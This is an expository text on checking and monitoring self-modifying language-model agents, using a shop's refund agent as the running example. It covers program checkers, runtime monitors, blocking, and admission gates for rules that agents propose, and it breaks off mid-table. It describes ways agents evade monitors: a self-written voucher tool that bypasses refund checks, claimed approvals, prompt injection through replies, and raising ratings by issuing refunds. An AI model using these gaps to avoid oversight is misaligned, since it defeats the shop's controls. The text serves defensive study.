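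The case that the definition leaves open can arise here. P might correctly output that G₁ and G₂ differ but give a wrong answer for one of the shuffled copies. The checker then outputs BUGGY, and the user loses a correct result.

### Results that come with a witness

A program can also make checking easy by supplying evidence with its result. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes algorithms that return a *witness* with each output, which is evidence that a simple program can verify. One example is deciding whether the points of a graph can be coloured with two colours so that every line joins points of different colours. The witness is the colouring if the answer is yes, and a closed loop with an odd number of lines if the answer is no, because two colours can't alternate all the way around such a loop. The user can verify the loop without knowing why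 every graph that can't be coloured this way contains one.

Blum and Kannan mainly check programs as they are, but a certifying algorithm must be designed to produce extra output for the checker. McConnell and colleagues count more than 100 problems that have certifying algorithms. They also point out that a certifying program is tested on every input it receives, whereas ordinary testing works only on inputs whose correct output is already known.

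The refund agent could supply a witness by attaching the approval number to any payment request that needs approval, so that the payment program has only one record to look up. An approval number is easier to produce than the evidence in proof-carrying code, because it covers one payment rather than everything a program might do.

### Self-testing and self-correcting

A checker that outputs BUGGY leaves the user without an answer. Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed that, for some problems, a program that is right on most inputs can be used to find the right answer for any input. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) summarizes the method. A *self-tester* estimates whether the program is right on most inputs. If it is, a *self-corrector* uses it to compute the correct output for any input, with an error probability the user can choose.

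The simplest case is a linear function, where f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Take f(x) = 7x, keeping only the last three digits, so that f(250) = 750. Suppose P computes this function but is wrong on 1% of inputs, including 250, where it returns 740. The self-corrector picks a random number r, say 613, and computes P(863) − P(613). These outputs are 41 and 291, and 41 − 291 = −250, which equals 750 modulo 1,000.

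This works because 863 and 613 are each uniformly random inputs when considered separately. P is wrong on each with probability 1%, so the probability that it is wrong on at least one is at most 2%. Taking the majority answer from three independent attempts reduces the probability of error to about 0.1%, even on an input where P always fails.

The self-corrector needs a program that is right on most inputs, and the linearity test provides part of the evidence that it is. Each round of the test picks x and y at random and rejects the program if P(x) + P(y) ≠ P(x + y). A round uses only three outputs, the fewest possible according to *Linearity Testing* (Moshkovitz, 2016). *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, by Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues, studies how the chance of rejection depends on the program's distance from the nearest linear function, which is the fraction of inputs on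 which the two differ. For programs that turn a string of bits into a single bit, the chance of rejection in each round is at least as large as that distance. A program of this kind that differs from every linear function on at least 10% of inputs therefore passes 100 rounds with probability at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, about one in 38,000.

A program can pass this test and still compute the wrong function. For example, a program that always returns zero always passes, since 0 + 0 = 0. So the self-tester also has to use a fact about the particular function, in this case that f(1) = 7. It can pick random values of x and check that P(x + 1) − P(x) is 7.

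Kompella and Adleman apply similar reasoning to modular exponentiation, the calculation behind RSA encryption. It raises a number a to a power b and keeps the remainder after division by m. Their checker relies on the identity aᵇ · aᶠ = aᵇ⁺ᶠ. It first tests that P is right for most exponents, then picks a random f and checks whether P's outputs for b, f and b + f satisfy the identity. The fastest known method of computing the answer needs a number of multiplications proportional to the length of b in bits, while the checker's work grows with the logarithm of that length. For a 2,048-bit exponent, the logarithm is 11, though the checker's work also depends on const factors and the desired confidence.

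### Why a rewrite leaves the guarantee intact

Blum's definition requires a checker to work for every program P. Its designer studies the problem and never looks at the program, so a checker for matrix products works equally well on code by an expert, a student or a language model. Kompella and Adleman list this among the advantages of checkers, because a new program for the same problem needs no new checking effort. A self-modifying component is in effect a series of new programs for the same problem, so the supervisor can check version 500 with the same checker as version 1 and the same bound on error. A test score for one version, however, is only indirect evidence about the next.

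A checker examines the result that the software, operating system and hardware produce together, so its guarantee covers errors caused by a faulty processor as well as bugs in the code.

The definition treats P as a fixed function, which limits how a supervisor can use checkers that run P several times. If the agent edits itself between runs, the outputs come from different programs, and comparing them may show nothing about either program. The supervisor should therefore run these checks on a frozen copy of the agent. A language model that returns different outputs for the same input causes similar trouble. Freivalds' test avoids the problem because it needs only one finished result. The definition also assumes that P halts, so in practice the supervisor needs a time limit.

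### What the refund agent's checker can and cannot decide

Program checking began with problems from algebra, graph theory and optimization. Kannan, Kim and colleagues explain in *A Retrospective Look at the Monitoring and Checking (MaC) Framework* that these problems suited it because the functions involved have a mathematical definition of correct output, independent of any program, and satisfy simple consistency conditions that a checker can test. The paper also describes the hypothesis behind program checking, that checking a result often takes less computation than producing it. A checker is worth having when this is true and someone can state what a correct result is.

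The refund limit passes easily on both counts. The shop's records settle whether a payment broke it, and looking them up costs far less than running a language model through a conversation. The check needs no random choices, so it is wrong only if the records or the lookup are wrong. (Blum's checkers examine a finished output, and a rule about the order of events inside a conversation needs a monitor.)

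Writing the definition still takes care. If the agent refunds a 120-dollar order in two payments of 60 dollars, a checker that examines payments one at a time will accept both, so the shop has to decide whether the limit applies to a payment, an order or a customer. Kannan and colleagues add that a specification should describe behaviour more abstractly than the program does, because a step-by-step description would fit only one implementation. The shop would therefore write the rule in terms of payments and approvals. A rule such as "the agent follows line 12 of its rule file" would lose its meaning as soon as the agent rewrote line 12.

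The requirement to resolve 95% of ordinary requests correctly is harder to check, but it can be split into parts. If a customer asks where a parcel is, a short program can compare the agent's reply with the tracking database. Programs can check delivery dates, prices and refund totals in the same way.

But suppose a customer asks which of two coats would be better for a wet climate, and the shop wants to know whether the agent gave helpful advice. No record or formula gives the right answer. Customer ratings would measure satisfaction, which the agent can raise by giving refunds. A second language model could grade the reply, but its grade would also need checking, and it may make the same mistakes as the agent. Having staff grade a sample of replies is probably the best standard available, but judging the advice properly takes about as much thought as giving it, so this fails the condition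 that checking take less work than the task itself.

The guarantee of 1 − 1/2^k depends on π(I), the correct output, and nobody has specified π for helpful advice, so faster computers won't remove this difficulty.

### Testing relations between outputs

The shop can still test how the agent's answers relate to one another, which software engineers call *metamorphic testing*. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 37 degrees still knows it equals the sine of 143 degrees, because the sine of any angle x equals the sine of 180 − x. If a program returns different values for the two, at least one is wrong.

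The supervisor can apply this to the refund agent by changing a detail of a request that shouldn't affect the outcome. The rule about upset customers told the agent to skip the order number, so the supervisor could send the same refund request twice, once in a calm tone and once in an angry one. If the calm version leads to a refund for order 5512 and the angry one to a refund for order 5521, the supervisor can tell that something is wrong without knowing which order the customer meant. It could also change the customer's name or list the same two coats in the opposite order.

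Because these tests need no stored answers, the supervisor can generate new tests for every version. It must allow for chance, since a language model may answer the same request differently each time. Suppose the agent refunds different orders in 30 of 200 calm-and-angry pairs. The supervisor should also send 200 pairs of identical requests. If the refunds differ in only four of those pairs, tone is very likely affecting the agent's decisions.

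Someone also has to justify each relation. Few people would dispute that a customer's name shouldn't affect a refund, but the shop may want its agent to treat an angry customer differently, perhaps by offering a call from a manager. The relation must then apply only to which order the agent chooses, not to its whole reply.

Metamorphic testing resembles the linearity test but has no similar theorem to support it. Kannan and colleagues note that designers of program checkers first proved that their consistency conditions were enough to establish correctness. Nobody has such a proof for advice about coats. An agent that always recommended the more expensive coat would pass all of these tests, because its answer would stay the same whatever the customer's name or tone and whichever coat came first. Similarly, a program that always returns zero passes the linearity test. The self-tester can expose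 that program by checking whether f(1) = 7, but the shop has no comparable fact about good advice to check against.

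## Monitors that watch each run

The refund limit depends on the order of events as well as the final result. Approval has to come before payment, so a conversation that ends with both on record may still have broken the rule. To catch this, the supervisor needs a monitor that reads the run's events in order.

Leucker and Schallhart use the name runtime verification for techniques that check whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given property. Typically someone writes the property in a formal language, a tool translates it into an automaton (a small machine with a few states), and the automaton reads the trace event by event. It can do this online, while the system runs, or offline, from a stored log.

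### From a rule to an automaton

The shop must first choose which events the monitor will read. *Introduction to Runtime Verification* stresses that this choice limits which properties anyone can state. For the refund rule, three kinds of event are enough:

- *Approval*: a member of staff records an approval for a refund on this order.
- *Large refund*: the agent makes a payment after which the refunds on this order total more than 100 dollars.
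- *Other*: anything else, such as looking up the order or replying to the customer.

The second definition uses a running total, so the agent can't avoid the rule by splitting a refund into smaller ones. The approval event has to come from the staff system's own records. Ferrando (2026) points out in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* that a model's claim of approval is no evidence of approval.

Suppose that each approval covers one large refund. In temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, the rule is:

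□( large → ●( ¬large S approval ) )

Here □ means "at every event", → means "implies", ● means "at the event before" and ¬ means "not". The expression x S y, read "x since y", means that y happened at some point and x has held ever since. So each large refund must come after an approval, with no other large refund in between.

The matching automaton has three states and starts in "no approval". Each row of the table gives the state that follows each kind of event.

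| Current state | Approval | Large refund | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| no approval | approved | violated | no approval |
| approved | approved | no approval | approved |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

In a good trace, a customer writes about a late parcel worth 240 dollars. The agent looks up the order, and the automaton stays in "no approval". A member of staff approves the refund, which moves the automaton to "approved". The agent pays the 240 dollars, which uses up the approval and returns the automaton to "no approval". The agent then tells the customer, which doesn't change the state.

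In a bad trace, the agent looks up the order and pays 240 dollars before anyone approves the payment, so the automaton moves to "violated". It stays there even if a member of staff notices and records an approval afterwards. Both traces then contain the same payment and approval, so a check of the final records that ignored which came first would pass both.

The monitor runs a separate copy of the automaton for each order, so that an approval for order 5512 does not also permit a refund on order 5521. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes the general form of such rules, in which an irreversible action on any object requires an earlier approval for that object. When Ferrando removed the labels linking events to particular incidents, his monitor allowed a report on one incident because staff had approved a report on another.

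A monitor is a program and may contain bugs, so researchers compare independently written versions. Ferrando ran one monitor and a separately written evaluator on every possible history of up to four events, drawn from six kinds, and found no disagreement in 5,910 verdicts. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a similar check against MonPoly, an established monitoring program, in which both flagged the same six moments across 18 traces. Such comparisons can expose a faulty translation of the formula, but not a formula that fails to express what the shop wanted.

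### Satisfied, violated or inconclusive

While a run is in progress, the monitor has seen only its beginning. Leucker and Schallhart therefore use three verdicts:

- *Violated*: no possible continuation of the run would satisfy the property.
- *Satisfied*: every possible continuation would satisfy it.
- *Inconclusive*: some continuations would satisfy it and others would not.

In the bad trace, the rule is violated from the moment of payment. In the good trace, the verdict is inconclusive while the conversation is open, because the agent could still issue another large refund without approval. When the conversation ends, the agent can take no further action and the verdict becomes satisfied. Leucker and Schallhart argue that a monitor with only two verdicts would mislead its users here, because it would have to report the rule as satisfied when the next event might break it.

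Some rules can be satisfied before the run ends. Suppose the agent must look up the order and must not pay anything until it has. Once it looks up the order without paying first, no later event can break this rule.

### Safety and liveness

A *safety* property, such as the refund limit, forbids something, and any violation shows up in a finite trace. A *liveness* property requires something to happen eventually, so the agent could still comply no matter how long it has delayed.

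This difference limits what a monitor can report. The table applies to an endless stream of events, such as the log of an agent that runs continuously.

| Requirement | Kind | Can the monitor report a violation? | Can it report satisfaction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No large refund without approval | safety | yes | no |
| The agent eventually replies | liveness | no | yes |
| Every refund is eventually confirmed to the customer | liveness | no | no |
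| The agent looks up the order, and pays nothing until then | both | yes | yes |

A property is *monitorable* if a monitor can reach a final verdict about it. The confirmation rule is not monitorable on an endless stream, because after any finite trace the agent might still confirm every refund it has made, or might make another and never confirm it. Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb, in *If At First You Don't Succeed*, conclude that any requirement that something must happen infinitely often is also not monitorable.

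The shop can make the rule monitorable by adding a deadline. "Confirm every refund within ten minutes" is a safety property, because a violation is visible once ten minutes have passed. The shop can also use the end of the conversation as the deadline. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a monitor for language-model agents that takes this approach. ContrAgent treats an unconfirmed refund as a pending obligation, reminds the agent of it at the end of the session, and records a failure if the agent still does nothing.

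### What the component could have done

Some requirements concern what the component is able to do as well as what it does. Suppose the shop wants consistent decisions, so an agent that can grant a particular refund request must not also be able to refuse it. One conversation isn't enough to check this requirement. If the agent grants the refund, the trace shows that it could grant it, but not whether it could have refused.

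Achilleos and colleagues study this problem with a server that must not be able both to receive a query and to close the connection from the same starting state. A trace that begins with a query and another that begins with a closure together prove a violation, though neither does alone. The shop could likewise start the agent twice from the same saved state with the same request. If the agent granted the request once and refused it once, that would prove it inconsistent. Matching outcomes would not prove it consistent, however many runs the shop tried, because the next run might differ.

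Combining runs is harder when the requirement concerns a later point in the conversation. Two runs can produce identical events and still leave the system in different internal states, so seeing one action after the first run and a different one after the second doesn't show that a single state allowed both. Achilleos and colleagues deal with this by assuming that certain actions always lead to the same state. Both runs must also use the same frozen copy of the agent, as with checkers that run a program several times.

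### Blocking the action before it takes effect

Runtime verification in the strict sense only detects violations. To prevent one, the supervisor must hold the action while the monitor decides, and Ferrando proves that this works under four conditions. For the refund agent, they amount to the following:

- Every payment passes through a point where the supervisor can hold it.
- The supervisor handles payments one at a time, so the monitor always knows which ones are complete. If it checked two 60-dollar refunds on one order simultaneously, each check would find a previous total of zero and both payments would go through.
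- The monitor rejects every payment that would break the rule, and no payment proceeds without its verdict.
- A rejection reliably stops the payment, and so does a crash or timeout in the monitor.

The shop has not broken the rule before its first payment, and each payment that the supervisor releases keeps it unbroken. This proves that the rule holds after every payment. If a shop dropped the last condition and let refunds through when the monitor was down, perhaps to avoid annoying customers, the guarantee would lapse during every outage.

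Blocking also requires deciding whether the automaton reads attempted or completed payments. If it reads attempted payments, one blocked attempt puts it permanently in "violated", and the supervisor then refuses every later refund on that order, including approved ones. That may be right if the shop wants to halt the agent after any attempted breach. If not, the automaton should read completed payments. The supervisor then checks whether a proposed payment would lead to "violated", and if so blocks it and leaves the state unchanged. The attempt is recorded in a separate audit log. Ferrando warns against resetting the monitor after each rejection, because a reset could erase an approval that was still valid.

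Blocking works for safety properties, but it can't make an agent send a confirmation. When ContrAgent rejects a call, it also sends the agent a message explaining why and what to do first, such as checking the refund policy.

### A neural network that learned in flight

NASA faced the same choice between detecting and preventing when it tested a neural network flight controller on the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 fighter. According to *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, the network learned in real time during flights in 2006, while the flight control system introduced intentional failures.

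Larson, Burken and colleagues explain the design in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*. A reference model specified how the aircraft should respond to the pilot, and a conventional controller corrected the difference between that response and the real one. The network learned patterns in the remaining errors and added its own corrections. A mathematical proof showed that the tracking error and the network's weights would stay within bounds. But the network ran on a single processor with no backup, and the engineers worried that a fault there could push a control surface to an extreme position and hold it there. They therefore gave the flight control computers monitors that would disengage the network and return to conventional control.

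One monitor disengaged the network when a flight measurement passed a set limit. While preparing for flight, the engineers inserted a fault that pitched the aircraft's nose up. The monitor tripped at 6 g (six times normal gravity), too late to stop the aircraft's momentum from carrying the response to about 10.5 g. In a similar roll test, the monitor never tripped because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit, but the engineers still judged the response unacceptable. They added another monitor, a "floating limiter", which held the pitch response to about 2.3 g.

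Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues proposed monitoring the learning itself. *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems* describes their stability monitor for an earlier network in the same NASA programme. It computes a *Lyapunov function*, a number that is zero at a chosen resting state, positive elsewhere, and never increases while the system is stable. If the number starts to rise, the network may be failing to settle. A second program, a novelty detector, draws a boundary around data from normal flight and flags points outside it. In simulations of a jammed tail surface and of an aileron that had lost half its area, the novelty scores rose after the failure. These simulations don't establish how either program would perform in flight.

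Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes flights in which the team abruptly made the aircraft less stable, with and without the network's help. Bosworth's slide summary of the programme reports that the network generally behaved as predicted and that the only safety disengagements followed very aggressive pilot inputs. However, when the network adapted to a frozen tail surface, the aircraft became prone to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections reinforce the movement they are meant to stop. The monitors apparently did not disengage the network for this. Each limit applied to the size of a measurement, whereas the oscillation arose from the pilot and the network adapting to each other.

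### Monitors for language-model agents

A language-model agent is easier to stop than an aircraft because it usually affects the outside world through tool calls, and a program can hold a call before it runs. ContrAgent works at this point. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a refund policy, much like the shop's, that forbids any refund before an approval or above 42 dollars.

ContrAgent was tested with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with explicit procedures. Without the procedures, the agent avoided the forbidden action in 32% of the tasks that had one. ContrAgent raised this to 98%, while success on permitted tasks went from 91% to 90%. A second language model that judged every call also reached 98%, but it blocked so much that success fell to 24%. With the procedures written into its instructions, the agent avoided the forbidden action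 in 94% of tasks and succeeded on 64% of the permitted ones.

These results probably show the approach at its best. The benchmark's procedures were already explicit enough to translate into formulas, and two of the three researchers work for the company whose software ContrAgent was developed from. ContrAgent's protection was less complete against attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads. In recorded runs from 22 models, it cut the success rate of such attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks it missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some, for example, worked through the agent's written reply, which ContrAgent's tool-call rules didn't cover.

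Monitors can also find faults that a check of the final result misses. On another customer-service benchmark, an older model, Claude 3.7, reached the correct final state in many runs, but in 97% to 99% of those runs it broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. That rule may matter little to a customer, but a check of the outcome alone would also miss a skipped approval.

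An agent may need several monitors because different rules depend on different information. Ferrando combined a temporal monitor, which checked approvals and the order of actions, with a program that checked the content and destination of reports. A script made 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe. Each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through, but together they blocked all six without blocking any safe ones. Because the requests were scripted in advance, the experiment tests how the monitors work together rather than how often a real agent misbehaves.

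Checking a formula adds little delay. In Ferrando's measurements, a tool call took 0.30 milliseconds with the framework installed but no monitors, 0.57 with one monitor and 1.17 with eight. Those monitors returned a verdict immediately, so the figures exclude the time needed to check a real rule. ContrAgent, which did check rules, added 0.16 milliseconds per call in the attack tests. On SOPBench it added a median of 0.135 seconds to a task, compared with 1.34 seconds for the second language model. The simplest checks in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification* took about 1.4 microseconds.

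Monitoring adds more overhead when a language model writes the rules during the run. *VIGIL* (2026) reports an average of 4.38 seconds per trace for a system of this kind, with 92.5% of that time spent on one model call that turns the policy into a checkable form. Storing the compiled policy would avoid repeating that call. Systems are difficult to compare because few researchers publish such figures. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey from August, found no overhead measurement for five of the six enforcement systems it compared.

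### After the component changes

Because the refund automaton reads only approvals and payments, it stays the same when the agent rewrites its rule file.

Xiao and colleagues tested a more drastic change by replacing the model. With a weaker version of Gemini, safety with written instructions fell from 94% to 45%, while safety with ContrAgent stayed at 98%. They also applied the same rules to recorded runs from 23 models. The monitor wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the models, and at most 4.5% for the others. However, all of these models used the same tools, and a self-modifying agent may write new ones.

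Suppose the refund agent writes a tool that issues store vouchers. A 240-dollar voucher costs the shop money, but it produces no refund event, so the monitor reports no violation. Ferrando states more generally that if two histories produce the same observations but require different verdicts, no monitor limited to those observations can be right about both. Missing events can also cause false alarms. When one of his monitors stopped receiving approvals, it blocked both of the legitimate requests in the test. The shop could reduce this risk by blocking every new tool until someone has decided which events its calls should produce.

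A change to the agent can also break a rule that counts steps. Ferrando's temporal monitor required an approval within the last six steps. If a new version of the agent looked up more records between the approval and the action, the approval would expire sooner, even if no more time had passed. Similarly, a rule that requires one event to come immediately after another fails if a harmless extra event comes between them. Rules that use "since", or a deadline in minutes, are less likely to fail when the agent changes how it works.

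### When the requirement changes

Sometimes the shop itself changes the rule. It could stop the old monitor and start a new one, but the new one would begin in the "no approval" state. If staff had just approved a refund, the new monitor would have no record of the approval and would block the payment.

Carwehl, Vogel and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements*, solve this by editing the automaton while it runs and keeping its current state. In their example, when a central hub requests data from a network of medical sensors, the thermometer and then the pulse sensor must reply within two seconds. If the patient gets worse and staff add a glucose sensor, the automaton gains another state in which it waits for the glucose reading, and it keeps its record of the replies that have already arrived.

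The instruction to change the automaton joins the same queue as the events, so the monitor checks events ahead of it against the old rule and events behind it against the new one. Carwehl and colleagues define five kinds of edit: changing a deadline, replacing an event, adding a required response, removing one, and splitting an ordered sequence of responses into separate requirements. Each edit specifies what happens to the current state. For example, if the monitor is waiting for the thermometer when someone removes that requirement, it then waits for the pulse sensor.

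On a small 16-megahertz Arduino computer, the monitor processed an event in 0.13 milliseconds on average, and editing an automaton was more than five times faster than replacing it. The monitor correctly classified all 180 generated test traces, half of which contained violations.

The method preserves what the monitor has learned, but it doesn't determine whether the new requirement is good. Carwehl and colleagues leave that decision to a person. The refund agent's supervisor should also leave it to a person, because an agent that could raise its own refund limit could make a violation permitted.

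## Tests that decide whether a change is kept

A monitor can enforce the refund limit on every version of the refund agent, but it can't show whether a new rule makes the agent better at its job. The gate has to test that by comparing the candidate with the current version before the candidate replaces it.

The tests must check that a change fixes the failure it targets and leaves other behaviour intact. An agent usually proposes a change after something has gone wrong, and the change often fixes that failure because the agent wrote it with that failure in mind. Damage is more likely to appear in requests unrelated to the failure.

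A change can raise the average score and still break requests that used to work. Suppose the current version handles 90 of 100 test requests correctly, and the new version fixes six of the ten failures but breaks four of the other 90. The new version scores 92, so a test that compares only averages accepts it, and customers with those four kinds of request start getting wrong answers.

### Protected cases, replay and forward trials

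The supervisor reruns its protected cases to detect such losses, so it has to store everything each rerun needs. For a refund request, it stores the customer's messages, a copy of the order records as they stood that day, and the agent's original score.

In a *replay*, the supervisor runs the candidate on stored cases, both old failures and protected cases, and compares the new scores with the recorded ones. Both versions face the same requests, so a difference in score can't come from one version getting easier requests. Replay works only if the supervisor can recreate the original situation, which is simple when that means copying an order database and much harder when the task altered a whole computer.

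A *forward trial* runs the candidate change on the next tasks that arrive and counts how often the original failure recurs. It needs no stored cases, but the new tasks may be easier, which could lower the count even if the change didn't help, and a bad change affects real customers. Because the trial counts only the failure that prompted the change, it can't detect other problems the change causes.

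### The admission rule on the refund agent

Tayebati and colleagues built a gate that uses replay where it can and forward trials where it can't. Each run receives several scores between 0 and 1, for example for completing the task and for calling the right tools. After a replay, the gate accepts a candidate only if both of these hold:

- The score that the candidate was meant to improve rises by at least 0.05 on at least one old failure.
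- No score on any replayed case falls by 0.05 or more.

A fall of that size means rejection, however large the improvement. One round replays at most three old failures and two protected cases.

Suppose the refund agent proposes its rule to skip the order number whenever a customer sounds upset. When the gate rejects it, the agent proposes a narrower version that skips the number only if the customer has a single open order. The invented scores below show how well each version handles five stored cases.

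| Stored case | Incumbent | Skip for all upset customers | Skip only with one open order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old failure: upset, late coat | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Old failure: upset, missing scarf | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Old failure: upset, two late parcels | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Protected: calm, question about a price | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Protected: upset, two open orders | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.93 |

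The broad rule raises the late-coat score by 0.35 and the average over all five cases from 0.64 to 0.68. A gate that checked only the old failures, or only the average, would accept it. The admission rule rejects it because the customer with two open orders now gets a refund for the wrong one, which lowers the score for that case by 0.35. The narrow rule raises the late-coat score by 0.32 and lowers no score by more than 0.02, so the admission rule accepts it.

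This outcome depended on the supervisor picking the right protected case. Suppose the shop has stored 40 protected cases, and only one involves an upset customer with two open orders. If the supervisor draws two cases at random, it picks that one 5% of the time. In the other 95% of rounds, the broad rule would probably pass.

Replaying all 40 protected cases would catch the regression, but a rule that rejects a candidate for any failure would also reject harmless changes by chance. A language model may fail a request it handled yesterday even if its rules have not changed. If the agent gets each protected case right 95% of the time, a harmless candidate fails at least one of two cases about 10% of the time and at least one of 40 about 87% of the time. The rule can therefore use only a few cases before it rejects most harmless candidates.

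### The Self-Healing Harness

Tayebati and colleagues call their system the Self-Healing Harness. It surrounds an ordinary agent and takes each failure through four stages.

The *Detect* stage scores the agent after every turn. A low score halfway through a long task may only mean that the work is unfinished, so the harness looks at how scores change over time. If ten turns pass without a gain of at least 0.02 while the best score so far is below 0.5, or if a score drops more than 0.15 below the best so far, the harness checks whether the agent also called a tool wrongly or failed the task. It stores the session for later replay only if the agent did either.

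At the *Notice* stage, the harness writes its finding to a workspace outside the conversation, where the agent can look it up. At the *Heal* stage, the agent reads the notice, inspects the faulty turn and writes a candidate rule. The rules in force at the end averaged 348 characters. The admission rule applies at the *Validate* stage. If replay is impossible, or three attempts at it are inconclusive, the harness uses a forward trial over the next three sessions instead.

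The forward trial is easy to pass. The harness has no earlier record to compare against, so it sets the earlier failure rate to 100%, and a candidate passes unless the failure recurs in all three sessions. A useless rule aimed at a failure that occurs in half of all sessions would pass 87.5% of the time.

The choice of protected cases is another weakness. The harness stores a session only if something in it went wrong, and then protects whichever scores were good. It therefore never protects sessions that went well throughout, which for a shop would leave out most ordinary business.

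### What the paired runs found

The researchers compared the agent with and without the harness in 16 pairs of runs. They used two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Terra and Luna, and two of Anthropic's Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5. Each model worked through four sets of tasks:

- 168 tasks from AppWorld, in which an agent operates simulated apps.
- 10 tasks from Terminal-Bench, in which it works at a computer's command line.
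- 114 retail and 50 airline conversations from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark.

Both members of a pair used the same model, tasks and order, and attempted every task four times.

The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate kept 1,244 of them (54%). Replay decided 803 proposals, accepting 420 and rejecting 383. Of the rejected rules, 172 did not improve the failure they were written for. The other 211 fixed their target but damaged a protected case, in one instance lowering a task-completion score by 0.60. Each round replayed at most two protected cases, chosen without regard to the rule under test, so the true number of damaging proposals was probably higher.

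The paper attributes the remaining 1,503 proposals to forward trials, but its table of validation events lists only 1,479 forward-trial events, and 1,040 of those concern just 70 rules on Terminal-Bench. Because these figures conflict, readers can't determine how many of the accepted rules were ever tested on a protected case. The 70 Terminal-Bench rules were not, because testing one by replay would have meant rebuilding the whole task environment. The gate accepted all 70 of them, compared with between 34% and 44% of proposals on AppWorld, where most validation was by replay.

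The average task completion score was higher with the harness in all 16 pairs, but the gains were mostly small. The 95% confidence interval for the gain excluded zero in only two pairs. The score rose from 0.701 to 0.723 with GPT-5.6 Terra on AppWorld, and from 0.669 to 0.701 with Claude Sonnet 5 on the retail conversations. Gains in all 16 pairs would be very unlikely if the harness had no effect and the pairs were independent, but the pairs are not fully independent because four models worked through the same tasks. The researchers also ran the whole experiment with a single random seed.

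The evidence that the gate produced the gains is weaker. The baseline agent wrote no rules, so the comparison measures the combined effect of noticing failures, writing rules and filtering them. To isolate the gate's effect, the same agent would have to keep every rule it writes. The researchers designed that run but did not carry it out. The 211 rejections give some indication of how it might have gone, but they are not conclusive. Some of the rejected rules might have done no harm in live use, and an agent that kept an early bad rule would have met different failures afterwards and written different rules.

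Checking raised the total cost to 1.72 times the baseline. Spending on the tasks rose from $177.06 to $211.46, and writing and testing repairs added $92.90. The delay may matter more to a shop with customers waiting, because the agent pauses after each turn until its scores arrive. The paper reports a slowdown of roughly 1.7 to 7 times, but its table includes a retail run that slowed even more, from 20 seconds per attempt to 175.

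Two faults in the testing setup also affected the work. During development, the language models that graded the agent marked it down for consulting the harness's own tools. This happened in 14% of the sampled grading explanations and produced 31 false scores of zero. Clearer instructions reduced these figures to 0.17% and one. On the airline tasks, the researchers set the replay length limit in turns, but the benchmark counted messages, so many replays stopped before reaching the behaviour under test.

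### When rules that passed one by one do harm together

With GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, the harness helped at first but later did harm. The agent with the harness scored 0.017 higher than the agent without it over the first quarter of the tasks, 0.009 higher over the second, 0.006 higher over the third, and 0.016 lower over the last. This decline occurred even though each accepted rule had passed its own test, while the average number of rules in force grew from 13 to 70.

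The decline may have occurred because the rules gave conflicting advice or because the agent had too much text to read. By the last quarter, it was processing 2.5 times as much text per turn as the baseline agent. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The decline could also be due to chance. Its p-value is 0.022, but the researchers tracked the trend in five configurations, and the chance of at least one result that extreme in five independent tests is about one in ten. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the number of rules grew from 10 to 47 and the advantage never disappeared.

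The harness has a *regression guard* against this kind of harm. It reruns all stored cases with every current rule in force and reports a failure if any score on any case has dropped by 0.05 or more. Tayebati and colleagues give three reasons it could not have caught the decline.

The replay test reruns only stored cases, which come from sessions where something went wrong, while the decline showed up across the whole stream of tasks. Its margin of 0.05 is also too coarse, because the advantage fell by 0.033 in total, and no case would have reached the margin even if every case had lost that much. A replay also may not reproduce the cause. If the trouble came from the agent searching through 70 rules during live work, rerunning an old case might not recreate that search.

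A shop could cover part of this gap by sending a small random share of requests to an agent with no learned rules. If that agent started to do better than the current one, the rules as a whole would be doing harm, whichever rule was responsible. This comparison needs many requests to detect a difference of 0.016, but it doesn't depend on having stored the right cases.

### Accepting a change only when wins reliably outnumber losses

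The harness rejects a change over a single lost case, even if the loss was due to chance. In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose a gate that counts gains and losses and accepts a change only if the gains exceed the losses by more than chance would likely produce.

The agents in this work improve by editing a skill document, which resembles the refund agent's rule file. SkillOpt, an earlier system, proposes the edits and keeps any that raise the average score on a set of test items. Because the scores are noisy, an edit that SkillOpt selects for its high score is likely to be worse than it looked, a problem known as the *optimizer's curse*.

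SAGE runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same items and ignores those on which they agree. That leaves w wins, which the candidate gets right and the incumbent gets wrong, and ℓ losses, where the reverse happens. A setting λ fixes how many wins it takes to make up for one loss. The gate accepts the candidate only if it meets three conditions:

- w − λℓ is greater than zero.
- The losses are no more than a set fraction of the items that the incumbent solved.
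- A result at least this good would be improbable if the candidate were no better than break-even.

For the last condition, suppose the candidate is exactly at break-even. Each of the w + ℓ disagreements is then a win with probability q = λ/(1 + λ), and the probability of at least w wins is

p = Σ C(w + ℓ, k) · qᵏ · (1 − q)^(w+ℓ−k), summed over k = w, …, w + ℓ.

With λ = 1, p is the chance of getting at least w heads in w + ℓ tosses of a fair coin. The gate requires p to be below a level the operator chooses, such as 0.05.

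| Wins | Losses | p if a loss counts as much as a win (λ = 1) | p if a loss counts double (λ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
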